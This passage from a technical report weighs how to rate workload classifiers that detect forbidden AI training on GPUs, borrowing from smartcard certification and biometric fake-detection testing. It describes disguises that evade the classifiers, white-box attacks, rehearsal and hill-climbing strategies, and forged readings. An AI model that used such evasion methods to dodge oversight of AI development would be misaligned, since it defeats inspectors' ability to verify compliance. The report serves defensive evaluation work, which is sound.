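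The smartcard score stays low because the attack is easy to repeat. If the second attacker also had to be an expert and needed specialised equipment and more than a month, exploitation would score 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. The total would then be 31, enough for AVA_VAN.5, even though the attack was no harder to discover. The generic table has no separate entry for how hard an attack is to repeat. A score of 22 is therefore of little use to a reader who does not know which table it came from, and negotiators could not use the number 31 for a classifier without also adopting everything that goes into it.

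### The testing behind a top rating

According to ENISA, testing a new chip from scratch for AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months once the vulnerability analysis is complete. Testing a product built on an already certified chip should take one to three person-months. Laboratories can depart from these guidelines if they explain why to the certification body.

The time score is an estimate of how long an attacker would need, which may differ from the time the testers spent. Testers may have experience, tools and procedures from earlier evaluations that outsiders lack. ENISA therefore asks them to rate the whole attack as if someone outside the laboratory carried it out. They often estimate the exploitation phase without performing it in full. The developer can challenge the estimate, and if the developer and testers cannot agree, the certification body decides.

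Testers are unlikely to attack a product for more than three months, but the table includes a step for attacks that take more than four months. They may use this step only as an exception, when well-understood results let them calculate how the time grows. For example, they might measure how much a chip leaks with some protections switched off and estimate how many recordings an attacker would need with them switched on. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If the developer disputes a solid extrapolation, the laboratory has to do tests beyond the planned work.

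Extrapolation of this kind works best when the remaining task is well defined, such as finding the rest of a key. Extrapolating from a failed attempt to fool a classifier is much less straightforward. If testers spend three months on disguises and the classifier catches them all, there is no obvious way to calculate what a fourth month would produce, and a new idea might defeat the classifier in an afternoon. Until somebody finds a reliable relationship between effort and detection rate, a classifier's rating could not credibly go much beyond the effort testers made.

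### Products that are not smartcards

Other industries have needed their own tables. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices whose enclosure helps protect the electronics inside, such as the tachographs that record truckers' driving hours. It scores samples mainly by how complete they are, because a device without its final software may be enough to study the casing. It counts time in working hours, and laboratories divide unattended machine hours by three. Two months of an expert's work scores 7 + 6 = 13 points for time and expertise in the generic table, 5 + 5 = 10 in the smartcard identification column, and 5 + 2 = 7 in the security-box table.

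For software, *D33.1 Addendum to CEM* (Bergé, Furgel and colleagues, 2015) provides a table and a set of attack methods for separation kernels, which keep programs on the same computer from interfering with one another. Its points for time, expertise and knowledge match those for security boxes, but its definitions and attacks are specific to separation kernels. For instance, it defines an expert as someone with deep knowledge of operating systems and virtualization, and one of its attacks uses a memory controller to reach an area that the kernel should protect.

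PSA Certified's scheme for connected-device chips also has its own catalogue of attacks and limits each evaluation to a fixed time (PSA Certified, 2024). GlobalPlatform published a new edition of the catalogue as *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025).

GlobalPlatform is an industry association that sets standards for secure chips and the software on them. It rates attacks using the smartcard method, but the chair of its attack experts is unhappy with the fit. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, argues that people apply the method beyond its intended uses because there are few established alternatives.

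One problem is that the method concentrates on physical attacks, because smartcards run fairly simple software. Connected devices run far more software, and their makers generally worry more about remote attacks. The number of chips an attack destroys has little relevance to rating a remote attack. It is also unclear how laboratories should evaluate a product that consists only of software.

The consequences of a successful attack differ too. Smartcards often share secret keys, so losing one key can be catastrophic for a whole class of cards. Many connected devices have unique keys, so breaking one exposes only that device. The damage becomes catastrophic if an attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on other devices. Manufacturers can also patch connected devices regularly, which is often difficult or impossible with smartcards.

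O'Donoghue adds that the method does not really consider attacks made up of several parts. His example is an attack on Qualcomm's *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a phone's processor for sensitive work. The attacker starts from an Android process that is already compromised, uses three weaknesses to run code inside the isolated area, and uses a fourth to take over its core. Each weakness alone scores only 6 to 8 points for identification, because an expert can exploit it fairly quickly with one device and standard equipment.

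The total for the whole attack depends on how the parts are combined. Adding the four scores gives between 24 and 32, but this counts the same expert and the same computer four times, which is why ENISA forbids such sums for security boxes. If the whole path is instead scored once, with an expert who needs more than a month, identification comes to 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, assuming that public information is enough. That seems low for something attackers rarely manage outside a laboratory. Most weaknesses are useless to an attacker, and finding four that work together is much harder than finding one.

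The low score can be defended because it is supposed to measure resources, and one expert with ordinary equipment could carry out the whole attack. But if success also depends on finding a rare combination, the method needs some way to account for the search. Points for extra time reflect part of it, though the smartcard table gives only one more identification point for work beyond four months.

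GlobalPlatform plans a catalogue of hardware and software attacks and a rating method that suits software. O'Donoghue proposes separating general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular type of product, and lists AI agents among the things that may affect an attacker's time. These plans still leave open whether the score should include conditions such as the attacker's existing privileges or an action by the victim.

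### A classifier copied to many sites

Several of these objections apply to workload classifiers. A disguise is mostly software and need not destroy any chips, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from counting copies. An evader may also combine several disguises.

In one respect, though, a classifier resembles a smartcard with a shared master key. If inspectors install the same classifier at a hundred data centers, an evader has to work out how to defeat it only once. The script is then a modified training program that engineers at the other sites can copy. A single operator with many sites would normally share the script in full, which is the worst case among criminals. Repeating the evasion could require little time or expertise, and that would make AVA_VAN.5 almost unattainable on the smartcard bands.

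Inspectors could try to make a disguise harder to reuse by taking different measurements or using a separately fitted classifier at each site, much as manufacturers give each device its own key. The benefit is uncertain because classifiers trained on similar recordings, unlike random keys, may well share blind spots. Developing a disguise against one classifier and trying it, unchanged, on the others could show how much this variation helps.

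Inspectors could also update the classifier, which is an advantage over a smartcard that nobody can patch. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized all the known disguises after retraining. However, inspectors first have to learn that a disguise exists, and a state that has found one has good reason to keep it secret.

A treaty would do better to state separately the effort needed to find an evasion and the effort needed to repeat it, because a single total could give the same grade to a classifier that fails at one site and a classifier that fails everywhere.

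The classifier would also need its own table and catalogue of attacks. The smartcard catalogue has nine families, including physical changes to a chip's circuits and attacks on its random numbers. Laboratories must consider at least these, though they don't have to carry out every attack. Hardware vendors, laboratories, certification bodies and others compiled the list. A first catalogue for classifiers could include the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari and Kimpson tested, and the forged and replayed readings that Gargiulo and Kulp describe.

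Setting the points would be harder. The smartcard table draws on long experience of evaluating similar products, while only a handful of attempts to evade workload classifiers have been published. Testers would need many more attempts before they could say, for example, how many weeks of work a machine-learning expert saves.

The parties would also have to decide who may read the catalogue. ENISA publishes only general outlines of the smartcard attacks and refers readers to the certification bodies for details. In a treaty between rivals, each side would want those details before trusting a rating, so the states most able to evade the classifier would know every disguise the testers had tried.

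## Error rates stated for a given strength of attack

An attack on a smartcard usually either extracts the key or doesn't, so a laboratory can score it and compare the score with the vendor's claim. A workload classifier, however, may catch most disguised training runs and miss a few, and the same disguise may work one day and fail the next. Certification bodies have dealt with this problem, first for passwords and later for detectors of fake fingerprints and faces.

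### Mechanisms that luck can beat

An attacker may guess a password on the first try, however good the password system is. Older versions of Common Criteria gave such mechanisms a separate grade, *strength of function*, which the University of Florida's *CC Terms* defines as the "minimum effort assumed to be required to defeat its underlying mechanisms". The grades were basic, medium and high, for attackers with low, moderate and high attack potential. CCMB's 1999 methodology made strength-of-function analysis a separate task at EAL 2, 3 and 4. Version 2.3 of Common Criteria, from August 2005, was the last to include the grade. Testers now rate these mechanisms within the general vulnerability analysis, as in the pass-number example.

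The old grade converted a chance of success into an amount of effort. That works for a pass number, because testers can calculate the chance that a guess is right and the terminal limits the number of guesses per hour. But nobody can calculate how often a gelatine finger will fool a fingerprint reader, so testers have to make gelatine fingers and count how often the reader accepts them.

### Counting the fakes that get through

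A *presentation attack* is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor, for instance with a silicone finger or a photograph of a face. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2024) sets out how to test detectors of such attacks. Testers group the fakes into *species*, which are sets of fakes that are made the same way and differ only in whose features they copy.

The main measure is the *attack presentation classification error rate*, or APCER. Suppose testers present fakes of species *s* to the detector *n* times. Let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the detector flags the *i*th presentation as an attack, and 0 if it takes the fake for a real person. Then

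APCER(*s*) = 1 − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

This is simply the share of fakes that the detector misses. To describe the detector's performance against attackers of a given strength, testers take the worst result among the species those attackers could make:

APCER at *AP* = max APCER(*s*), taken over all tested species *s* with an attack potential of *AP* or less.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of printed photographs, which require Basic attack potential, 6% of videos shown on a tablet, which require Enhanced-Basic, and 30% of silicone masks, which require Moderate. These percentages are its APCERs at the three levels. The rate never falls as the level rises, because an attacker who can make a silicone mask can also print a photograph.

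The matching false-rejection rate, the *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER), is the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks. In workload-classifier terms, APCER is 1 minus the detection rate, and BPCER is the false-alarm rate.

ISO/IEC does not let laboratories combine APCER and BPCER into one average. They can fix one and report the other, for example BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 5%. In one of the standard's illustrations, a system accepts no fakes when its threshold is so strict that it also turns away 65% of genuine users. With a looser threshold, it turns away 1% of genuine users and accepts 41% of fakes.

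### Why the worst species counts

The standard uses the worst species because a sensible attacker would use the most effective fake within reach. An average over species describes an attacker who picks fakes at random. ISO/IEC acknowledges that such an attacker, or one who picks whatever is easiest to make, would succeed less often than the maximum rate.

ISO/IEC also argues that the maximum is more reliable because attackers can use fakes that nobody tested. This reason is weaker because an untested species could still do better than any tested one, although the maximum leaves more margin than the average. The standard itself warns that the results provide no information about untested attacks.

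Tests omit some attacks because testers can't easily stage them. In a related standard on biometric security, ISO/IEC (2020) excludes identical twins, other close relatives, and people whose natural features happen to match many others from the evaluation of fake detection. Such people are hard to recruit for a test, but they may still get through the system.

### Joining an error rate to a Common Criteria verdict

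That related standard, ISO/IEC 19989, connects biometric testing to Common Criteria, which has no criteria for recognizing people or detecting fakes. According to ISO/IEC, it adds security requirements that vendors can include in a security target, such as one for detecting presentation attacks. It also gives testers extra instructions for most parts of an evaluation, including vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.2, AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4. On the Common Criteria side, Biometrics iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) is a January 2026 draft of standard requirements for unlocking a device.

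Common Criteria does not require every biometric product to detect fakes. A border gate that an officer watches constantly may not need a detector, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone is more likely to need one. If a product has a detector, the laboratory must test it.

The part of 19989 on presentation attacks (ISO/IEC, 2020) has the laboratory run functional tests first, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. Testers then carry out a vulnerability assessment, in which they vary the fakes in search of one that works and rate its attack potential.

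A product can pass the first stage and fail the second. ISO/IEC gives the example of a detector that has good error rates but that testers can beat repeatedly with a "golden fake". The product then fails if the fake is within the attack potential set for the evaluation.

The golden fake matters because two very different detectors can have the same miss rate. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks. The first has a 5% chance of missing any given fake each time an attacker presents it, so each attempt will probably fail, whichever fake the attacker uses. The second always catches 19 out of 20 fakes and never catches the other one, so an attacker who finds that fake can get past the detector every time.

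To tell these cases apart, testers have to repeat the attacks that worked. ISO/IEC describes a two-phase procedure in which testers first try many fakes, then focus on those that got through at least once. The strictest version counts a fake as successful if it gets through even once in the second phase. If the fake doesn't get through, testers should still try to improve its recipe or how they present it.

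An attack's success rate can also count toward the attack-potential score itself. The European research project BEAT proposed a points table for biometric attacks, and ISO/IEC lists success rate among its factors, along with how hard it is to obtain the victim's fingerprint or photograph. In such a table, an attack that rarely works can score higher, as a slow attack does. But the total alone doesn't show whether an attack is unreliable or takes a lot of effort. Stating APCER at a given attack potential reports how often attacks succeed separately from how much effort they take.

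### FIDO's levels and pass limits

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies fingerprint readers and other biometric components. It also certifies systems that check a remote user's face against an identity document. Its current rules, in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), simplify the BEAT factors into three levels.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for faces | Species tested |
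|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to a day | layman | standard | printed photograph; cheap deepfake made from one photograph | 6 |
| B | up to a week | proficient | standard or specialised | paper mask; video of the person | 8 |
| C | over a week | expert or experts | specialised or bespoke | silicone mask; 3D-printed face | 0 |

An attack belongs to Level B or Level C if even one of its factors reaches that level. Because attackers can buy a copy of the product, the FIDO Alliance assumes that they have easy access to it and know only what is public about it.

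The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes one fake of each species for each person. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in all. Four of the eight Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology. The laboratory counts how often a fake passes both the detector and the comparison with the victim's stored features. This is the *impostor attack presentation accept rate*, or IAPAR. Unlike APCER, it treats a fake that fools the detector but doesn't match the victim as a failure.

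Biometric components pass at the lower levels if they accept no more than 15% of the fakes in every species, or 22 out of 150. At the higher levels the limit is 7%, or 10 out of 150. Face verification systems must meet the 7% limit for every species and accept no more than 4% of all fakes, or 84 out of 2,100. The limit on wrongly rejected users is 5% or 7%, depending on the program and level.

FIDO Alliance's draft of January 2018 was more lenient than its later rules. It required an accept rate below 20% for only five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, as long as the rate for every species stayed below 50%. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% limit in 2021 as an easier option.

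An ordinary accuracy test would have made the system look much more secure. At the top level for components, the system must accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers who present their own face or finger. The limit for fakes is 7%, or 700 times as high. FIDO Alliance notes that the first figure gives no information about dedicated attacks. Likewise, a workload classifier's accuracy on honest training gives no information about how well it withstands deliberate attempts to fool it.

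The 7% limit also applies only to fairly weak attackers. In the generic Common Criteria table, a demanding Level B attack would score 1 point for a week's work, 3 for a proficient attacker, 4 for specialised equipment and 1 for easy access. The total of 9 is still in the Basic band. BEAT's own table would give different numbers, but a scheme that stops at Level B provides little evidence about attacks by experts who can work for months.

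The FIDO Alliance's accept rates also leave out *injection attacks*, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the system. This gap is closer to the problem of forged chip readings. For face verification, the vendor has to document its protections against these attacks, and the laboratory checks the document.

### A good average with one bad fake

Suppose face verification systems had to meet only the 4% limit on all fakes together. A system could then pass by rejecting every fake in 13 species and accepting 84 of the 150 in the fourteenth. Its average accept rate would be 84/2,100 = 4%, but its rate for the fourteenth species would be 84/150 = 56%.

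An attacker who knew which fake worked best would use only that one. The FIDO Alliance limits remote face verification to five tries. If the tries are independent, a fake with a 4% chance per try gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. For a fake with a 56% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98%. Judged by the average, the system would seem fairly safe, even though an informed attacker would almost always get in.

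The actual rules prevent this, because they allow at most 10 accepted fakes in any one species. The overall limit of 84 also excludes systems that are mediocre against every species. A system that accepted exactly 10 fakes in each species would meet every individual limit, but its total of 140 would exceed the overall limit.

Judging a system by its worst result is also stricter than the 7% limit suggests. Suppose a system has a true accept rate of 5% for each of 14 species. By chance, it will exceed 10 acceptances, and so fail, in a given species about 13% of the time. If the results are independent, its probability of passing all 14 is about 0.87¹⁴, or 14%. With a true rate of 3%, the probability rises to about 92%. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the published limits for this reason.

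### What 59 attempts without a miss can show

Suppose testers try an attack *n* times and the detector catches it every time. If the true miss rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A detector with a miss rate of 5% or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in twenty. This is the sense in which 59 attempts without a miss support a miss rate under 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 attempts the probability is 5.1%, which is slightly too high for that confidence level.

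| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Attempts needed with no misses | Attempts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If a test of *n* trials produces no misses, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The FIDO Alliance uses this rule for ordinary recognition errors, but mostly requires only 80% confidence, which lowers the limit to 1.61/*n*. For fakes, it compares the observed rate directly with the maximum permitted rate, without allowing for chance. A system that accepts 10 of 150 fakes has an observed rate of 6.7%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as about 11%.

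The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful. FIDO's 150 attempts per species use only 15 fakes, each presented ten times. If all the attempts fail and are independent, the upper limit is about 2%. But if a fake that fails once always fails, the 150 attempts count as only 15, and the limit is about 18%.

In July 2024, the FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's face verification product, Dynamic Liveness, with a 0.14% false-rejection rate and a 0.00% accept rate for fakes. If the laboratory made the standard 2,100 attempts, treating them all as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.14% on the average accept rate. The limit for any one species of fake is still between 2% and 18%, and the results give no limit for silicone masks, which belong to Level C.

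The claim about the worst species, however, stays just as strong when many species are tested. Suppose testers try each of 14 species 59 times without a miss. If any species had a true miss rate of 5% or more, it alone would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a miss. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that all 14 miss rates are below 5%. This takes 14 × 59 = 826 attempts. Spreading them unevenly would give a similar average but could leave some species almost untested.

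Measuring false alarms requires larger samples. The "rule of 30" requires enough genuine presentations to produce at least 30 errors, and ISO/IEC recommends using more than that. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 1%, testers would therefore need more than 3,000 genuine presentations.

### When the attacker can rehearse

The 59-attempt calculation also applies from the attacker's side. Suppose 5% of all disguises for a training run reliably defeat a classifier. An evader who can rehearse in private and tries 59 disguises at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A 5% miss rate therefore offers little protection against an evader with a copy of the classifier and a few weeks to spare.

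To protect against rehearsal, the laboratory has to make far more attempts than the evader. An evader who tries *m* random disguises has at most a 5% chance of success only if the share of disguises that work is below about 0.05/*m*. To establish this at 95% confidence, the laboratory needs around 58*m* attempts without the classifier missing one. For an evader with 1,000 rehearsals, that is about 58,000 attempts.

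Even this is optimistic, because evaders don't have to choose at random. Biometric systems face *hill-climbing* attacks, in which the attacker changes the input a little at a time and keeps each change that improves the system's score. ISO/IEC lists these among the attacks that need special consideration, and notes that any response from a detector may help an attacker understand how the detector works. Inspectors should therefore keep a classifier's scores from the operator, though this won't help if the operator can build a similar classifier.

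### What workload classifiers could borrow

The most useful feature to borrow from Common Criteria is the practice of stating claims for a given level of attack potential. For each level, a laboratory could report the lowest detection rate across the tested families of disguise and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. For example, it might report that a classifier caught at least 95% of runs in every family up to Moderate attack potential and wrongly flagged 1% of permitted workloads. It should also report the number of families and attempts.

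A family would correspond to a species of fake. Training at low intensity could be one family, and breaking up the regular timing of the work could be another. The laboratory would score each family's attack potential, then run enough attempts in each to support the claimed error rate. Ten families with 59 clean runs each would take 590 runs, which seems feasible if the runs are short. The laboratory should also repeat any run that escapes detection. The operator can copy a disguise exactly, because it is a program, so one that seems to have escaped by luck could easily turn out to be a golden fake.

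Testers would have to decide what counts as one attempt. In biometrics, an attempt is one presentation to the sensor, but a classifier may judge a training run every 30 seconds for months. If a disguise had a 95% chance of escaping each judgment independently, it would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 judgments, which would take 50 minutes. However, successive readings from one disguised run are probably very similar, so dozens of them may amount to little more than one attempt, and it is safer to count each whole run as one.

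The same choice affects false alarms. A rate of 1% per 30-second judgment means about 29 false alarms per chip per day. A treaty could not function if each of these led to an accusation, so inspectors would have to combine many judgments before raising an alarm, and the laboratory should test that whole procedure.

If a classifier gets no usable reading from a data center during a test run, the laboratory should count the run as missed, unless the treaty treats a gap in the data as a violation in itself. Biometric testing treats missing data the opposite way. If a sensor fails to read a fake finger, the FIDO Alliance counts the attempt as a failure for the attacker, because the attacker doesn't get in, whereas AI training continues even when the classifier can't read it.

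### Disguises without a catalogue

The comparison is weakest where it relies on a list of known attacks. A fake face has to be a physical object in front of a camera and resemble a particular person. Testers know the usual materials and can cover many of them with 14 species. Even so, FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to the list in 2023, at Levels A and B, and it expects an attack's level to change as knowledge of the attack spreads.

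Disguised workloads have no comparable list of materials. The evader can change anything about how the program runs, as long as the training stays useful. Many disguises have settings that vary continuously, such as how far to slow the training down. An error rate averaged over a family of disguises can hide a setting that the classifier handles badly, just as an average over species can hide a bad species. Testers would therefore have to search within each family for the setting that best evades the classifier.

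The boundaries between families are also partly a matter of convention. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, photographs from two models of printer count as two species. A laboratory could reach the required number of species with minor variations, which is one reason FIDO's secretariat approves the selection. A treaty body would need the same power over families of disguise, and states would probably argue about how it used that power.

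Experience with other AI systems suggests that new families of attack will appear. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) reviewed attacks on neural networks and similar systems for Germany's BSI in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. They observed that adaptive attackers may get around any single defence published by then, and recommended combining several kinds of protection. The finding may not transfer fully to workload classifiers, which read power and activity measurements instead of images, but it is a reason to doubt that the worst attack family tested against a classifier is the worst one possible.

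Tests on withheld families, like those of Rahman and Tajdari, give some evidence of how a classifier handles unfamiliar disguises. But increasing the sample size can't correct for a disguise that nobody on the team thought of.

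## Tests of workload classifiers against adapting evaders

The most extensive test of a workload classifier against evaders is Rahman and Tajdari's, released in June 2026. In each of five rounds, they designed disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how often it caught them, and retrained it on recordings of the new disguises. By the end they had 20 families of disguise and a classifier trained on all of them. They report in detail which disguises worked but say much less about how hard each one was to create, which an attack-potential rating depends on.

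### What the 98.2% covers

Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised what the chips were doing. They used nine models of NVIDIA GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), from a laptop part to the B200 found in data centers. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each. A training run that a treaty forbids would probably last weeks or months. Inspectors would have many more chances to notice it, but they would also see restarts, pauses and changes of pace that would not appear in a three-minute recording.

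They also tested a simpler rule, which flags any chip whose number of calculations per byte moved to or from memory is in the range typical of training. This rule would flag a lot of permitted work, since 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried on one GPU model fell in that range. The classifier therefore also looks at how the readings change over time.

The main result is 98.2% accuracy on 30-second stretches of readings, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The paper presents this as a baseline without adversaries, but the figure comes from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they must include most of the disguised ones. Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other four. Although no single run is used for both training and testing a classifier, different runs of the same disguise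 can be. The 98.2% therefore measures how well the classifier recognizes kinds of work it was trained on, disguised or not.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% per 30-second stretch would mean about 88 alarms a day from a chip doing only permitted work. Watching for longer doesn't seem to help much. Accuracy was 98.15% with five seconds of readings and no higher than 99.0% with longer stretches, up to two minutes. This suggests that the classifier's errors tend to persist through a run. If so, averaging over many stretches would remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent.

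The true rate in a data center could also be quite different. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not record inference servers handling many users at once, which is presumably what most chips would do under a treaty that permits inference.

The classifier transferred well to a new chip when it had been trained on several others. After training on eight GPU models, its accuracy on honest work from the ninth was above 99% every time. Accuracy often fell below 50% when it was trained on a single consumer model and tested on data-center chips. A certificate would therefore need to list the chips in the training data, much as the German passport certificate names one evaluated configuration.

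### Holding out one family at a time

Inspectors will eventually meet a disguise they have never seen. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on honest work and all but one of the 20 families of disguises, then measured how often it caught the family left out. They repeated this for every family.

The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families whose designers did not use the classifier's internals. Including the two *white-box* families, built by an evader who knew exactly how a classifier worked, lowers the average to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this average, apparently confusing it with the overall accuracy. Detection was at least 99.6% for all four families that spread training over several GPUs.

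Five families fell below 90%, at 87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6%. Under the worst-case rule from biometric testing, the study's result would be 59.1% without white-box evaders and 42.6% with them.

Even these figures could overstate the classifier's performance, because half of the families contain only one variant and results can vary widely within a family. The largest family has eleven variants, and a classifier trained only on honest work caught from 19% to 100% of runs, depending on the variant. If Rahman and Tajdari had tested only one of those eleven, they could have concluded that the whole family was always caught or that it usually escaped detection.

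The held-out test is also easier than the problem inspectors would face. When the classifier met a held-out family, it had usually already learned from other families in the same round, which often relied on similar ideas. An inspector who meets a new kind of disguise has only the old classifier. Rahman and Tajdari measured that too:

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detection by the classifier from the previous round | Detection after retraining, with the tested family held out |
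|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use; imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 (one GPU) | Combinations | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 (several GPUs) | Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In Round 3, for example, the existing classifier caught only about half of the new disguises. After retraining on related disguises, it caught at least 87% of each family. The 95.2% average is therefore a reasonable estimate of detection for new disguises related to those used in training. For new kinds of disguise, the detection rate of the previous round's classifier is more realistic.

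Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest structurally favors defenders. The first four rounds support this conclusion. The lowest detection rate for new single-GPU disguises rose from 6% to 20%, then 48%, then 83%, even though the evader moved last each time. As the catalogue of disguises grew, the classifier also got better at catching disguises that weren't in it. In Round 5, when the evader could study the classifier, the lowest rate fell back to 6%.

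### When the evader knows the classifier

For Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the classifier they had finished training in Round 4. The best resulting attack escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining on these attacks, the classifier caught all of them. When they held out each of the two white-box families in turn and trained on the other, the classifier caught 87.4% of one held-out family and 42.6% of the other.

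This is the source of the 43–87% detection rate in the paper's abstract, which was measured against an evader who knew the previous classifier, not the final one. Rahman and Tajdari report no attack designed against the final version, so its detection rate against a white-box evader is unknown. The closest evidence is the 6–100% from before retraining. They call for more white-box rounds to find out whether resistance improves in general, or whether an evader with access can always win, and with how much loss in performance.

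The 42.6% is also a rough estimate because it is based on only three variants. The study has 421 runs of 59 disguised workloads, or about seven runs each. If the three variants had the average number, the estimate uses about 21 runs. If each run counts as one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is then about 22% to 66%.

This hardest family disguises a light form of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model by adjusting relatively few parameters. The result is therefore less worrying for a treaty that only restricts training large models from scratch, but it would be a serious gap in one that also forbids improving existing models.

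Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier. They also released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so a developer would not need to steal it if a treaty body adopted that version. Whether a rating should assume white-box access in general depends on what a state could learn about the inspectors' tools.

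### What the tests leave out

The largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's study had eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They argue that bigger runs would be harder to hide, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Their multi-GPU results fit this argument, but they tested only traffic inside one server, and traffic between servers uses different connections.

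The study used only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard software framework for machine learning. A skilled evader could write lower-level code to control the chip more precisely, which the study did not test. In Common Criteria terms, it covers attackers with ordinary tools but leaves out a technique that takes more expertise. It also covers only NVIDIA chips released since 2020.

The most important assumption is still that nobody can falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections this would require: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel to the inspector, and a check that the monitoring software is the approved version. These protections would need their own attack-potential rating, because a state would forge the readings if that took less effort than disguising the work.

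### Reading power from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid some of this dependence by measuring a chip's supply current with their own probe. Their classifier distinguished undisguised training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not used to train it. They then tested four disguises on 17 models, recording each combination ten times. When they left each disguise in turn out of the training data, the classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which again involved light fine-tuning, 48–88% of the time.

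They raised that result to 98–100% by adding a rule that looks for a brief trace of training inside a recording that otherwise looks like inference. The improvement is real, but they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise was getting through, so that disguise no longer counts as unseen. The rule also added some false alarms on honest recordings that they had not used to calibrate it. An evader who knew about the rule might design around it, but they did not test this.

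Gargiulo and Kulp do record the evasion cost, in the form of lost training speed. If a disguise reduces the rate of useful training by a fraction *q*, the evader needs

1 / (1 − *q*)

times as much chip time to process the same amount of training data. They measured losses between 28.1% and 69.3%, so the evader would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much. For the disguise that was hardest to catch, the loss ranged from 33.8% on one model to 69.3% on another. There is no single price for a disguise, and the cheapest case matters most to an evader who can choose the model. The calculation also leaves out any loss of quality. Light fine-tuning restricts what the model can learn, however fast it runs.

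A meter further from the chip can also detect activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari put a household smart plug on one desktop computer and compared its power readings with those from the GPU. During honest machine learning and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. Under four of the families of disguise, the difference was 180–230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy. A classifier that uses only GPU readings can't detect this. The extra load might be harder to pick out among thousands of machines in a data center. However, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a whole-facility meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training, in which the chips go through each step together, and that hiding from the meter is expensive. Those results come from modelling the facility and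 the meter, so an evaluation laboratory would still want to see attacks on a real metered facility.

### Chips that nobody can trust

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator may have tampered with both the computer and the GPU. An inspector therefore sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response, rather than relying on reported readings. A chip busy with other work takes longer to respond.

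The experiments covered three kinds of puzzle that load different parts of the chip, plus a test of its memory. For the memory test, the inspector first fills much of the GPU's fast memory with random data (60 gigabytes on an H100). At unpredictable moments, the inspector asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data to slower memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. A 72-billion-parameter language model running on the same chip pushed out some of the data, and the delay was plainly visible.

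This is harder to fake than a counter, but it doesn't distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues can infer that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, and both workloads cause that. Their method might help to confirm that chips declared idle are idle. They do not give false-alarm or detection rates, and they say that the measurements are indications of use, not proof against an adversary. The memory test also ties up most of the memory by design, and the continuous puzzles slow down permitted work. Their checks can tell one GPU model from another but can't tell two identical GPUs apart, which is a serious limitation in a data center with thousands of them.

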